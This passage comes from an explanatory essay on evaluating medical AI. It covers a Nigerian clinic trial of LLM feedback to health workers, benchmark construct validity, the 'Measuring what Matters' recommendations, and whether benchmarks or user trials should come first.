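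The AI may have improved the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients and wrote a plan for each, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patients and treated them, then judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

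The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones, and the 0.9-point difference could be due to chance. The feedback also led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't detect significantly more disease.

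Academic physicians who hadn't met the patients also judged the plans for 59 of them from the written records. They found that AI assistance cut the share of plans with an error by about 16 points. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a reduction of less than 4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The academic physicians may have known more, especially about the long-term risks of high blood pressure, and 59 patients is a small number. Still, the result is a reason to discount the error reductions at Penda somewhat, because the raters there also saw only the notes.

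The study also shows that having users check a model's advice can provide little protection against its errors. The researchers had trained the health workers to treat the AI's feedback as potentially wrong. The AI's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, yet the health workers reported an AI error in only 0.5% of visits. They followed about a third of the suggestions and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

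### What a benchmark score is evidence for

Psychologists say a test has high construct validity when it measures what it claims to measure. An IQ test has high construct validity if people who score well on it really are more intelligent. NOHARM's scores are fairly direct evidence about the quality of written advice on difficult cases, but much weaker evidence about whether patients will be safe, because that also depends on how physicians and patients use the advice.

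Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford trial, also worked with Kearns and others on *Measuring what Matters* (2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Of these benchmarks, 46.6% offered no evidence that they measure what they claim to measure (construct validity). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own or that appeared in specialist journals, so the figures may not hold for medicine or law.

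The researchers make eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
2. Keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limitations of any older dataset the benchmark reuses.
5. Check for contamination and hold some questions back.
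6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors for patterns.
8. Justify why the score supports the claims made about it, with reference to real uses.

This is sound advice, and following it would have prevented several of the misleading claims about legal products. But most of it concerns the test itself, and a designer could follow the first seven recommendations without learning how people would fare with the model. Only the eighth addresses that question, and a written argument that a benchmark is relevant is a poor substitute for checking whether its scores predict what happens in use.

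### Should benchmarks or trials with people come first?

Bean, Payne and colleagues recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators base their judgments of how well chatbots interact with people on tests with real users, before any public release in healthcare. They recommend this because neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do with the chatbots. The ranking of the models was also unreliable, since Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when given the full scenario but mentioned them most often in conversation, although the differences in conversation could be due to chance.

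The main argument for benchmarks is speed. Wu and colleagues write that manual review can't keep up with the release of new models, and trials are slower still. The Oxford trial appeared 16 months after its last participant finished. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o, but by the time it came out in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had released several stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their results describe one moment and are not a fixed estimate of what AI can do. Running a benchmark first is also an ethical matter, since nobody should try a model on patients if a test on paper would have shown it was dangerous.

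Trials that measure rare harms are too slow to repeat for every model. Suppose that 0.35% of patients die or go to hospital, about the rate in the Penda trial, and that an AI tool would prevent a quarter of these events. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 125,000 patients. At the Penda trial's enrollment rate, recruiting them would take three years.

The objection about speed is convincing for trials of patients' health but weak for tests of how well people use a chatbot. The Oxford team collected all its data in under eight weeks, and the whole 16-month delay came afterwards. The team paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Designing the scenarios and analysing the results cost more, but a company that spends heavily on training a model can afford a test like this before a major release.

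Benchmarks still make sense as a first step, as long as developers keep testing the models that score well. A model that gives dangerous advice when it has all the facts is unlikely to do better when a patient leaves half of them out. A good score is less informative than a bad one, because the models in the Oxford study named relevant conditions almost every time when tested alone, but the people using them mostly didn't.

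Slow trials can also remain useful after the model they tested has been replaced, if they test how a product fits into people's work. Penda built AI Consult so that it could swap in a different model. It found that clinicians ignored alerts until someone coached them, and this will probably be true with the next model too. The software also has what Penda calls a shadow mode, in which the AI reads the notes of real visits but shows the clinician nothing. Penda used it to see which alerts the control group would have received. A clinic could test a new model this way before any clinician relies on it, although it wouldn't learn whether clinicians would act on the alerts.
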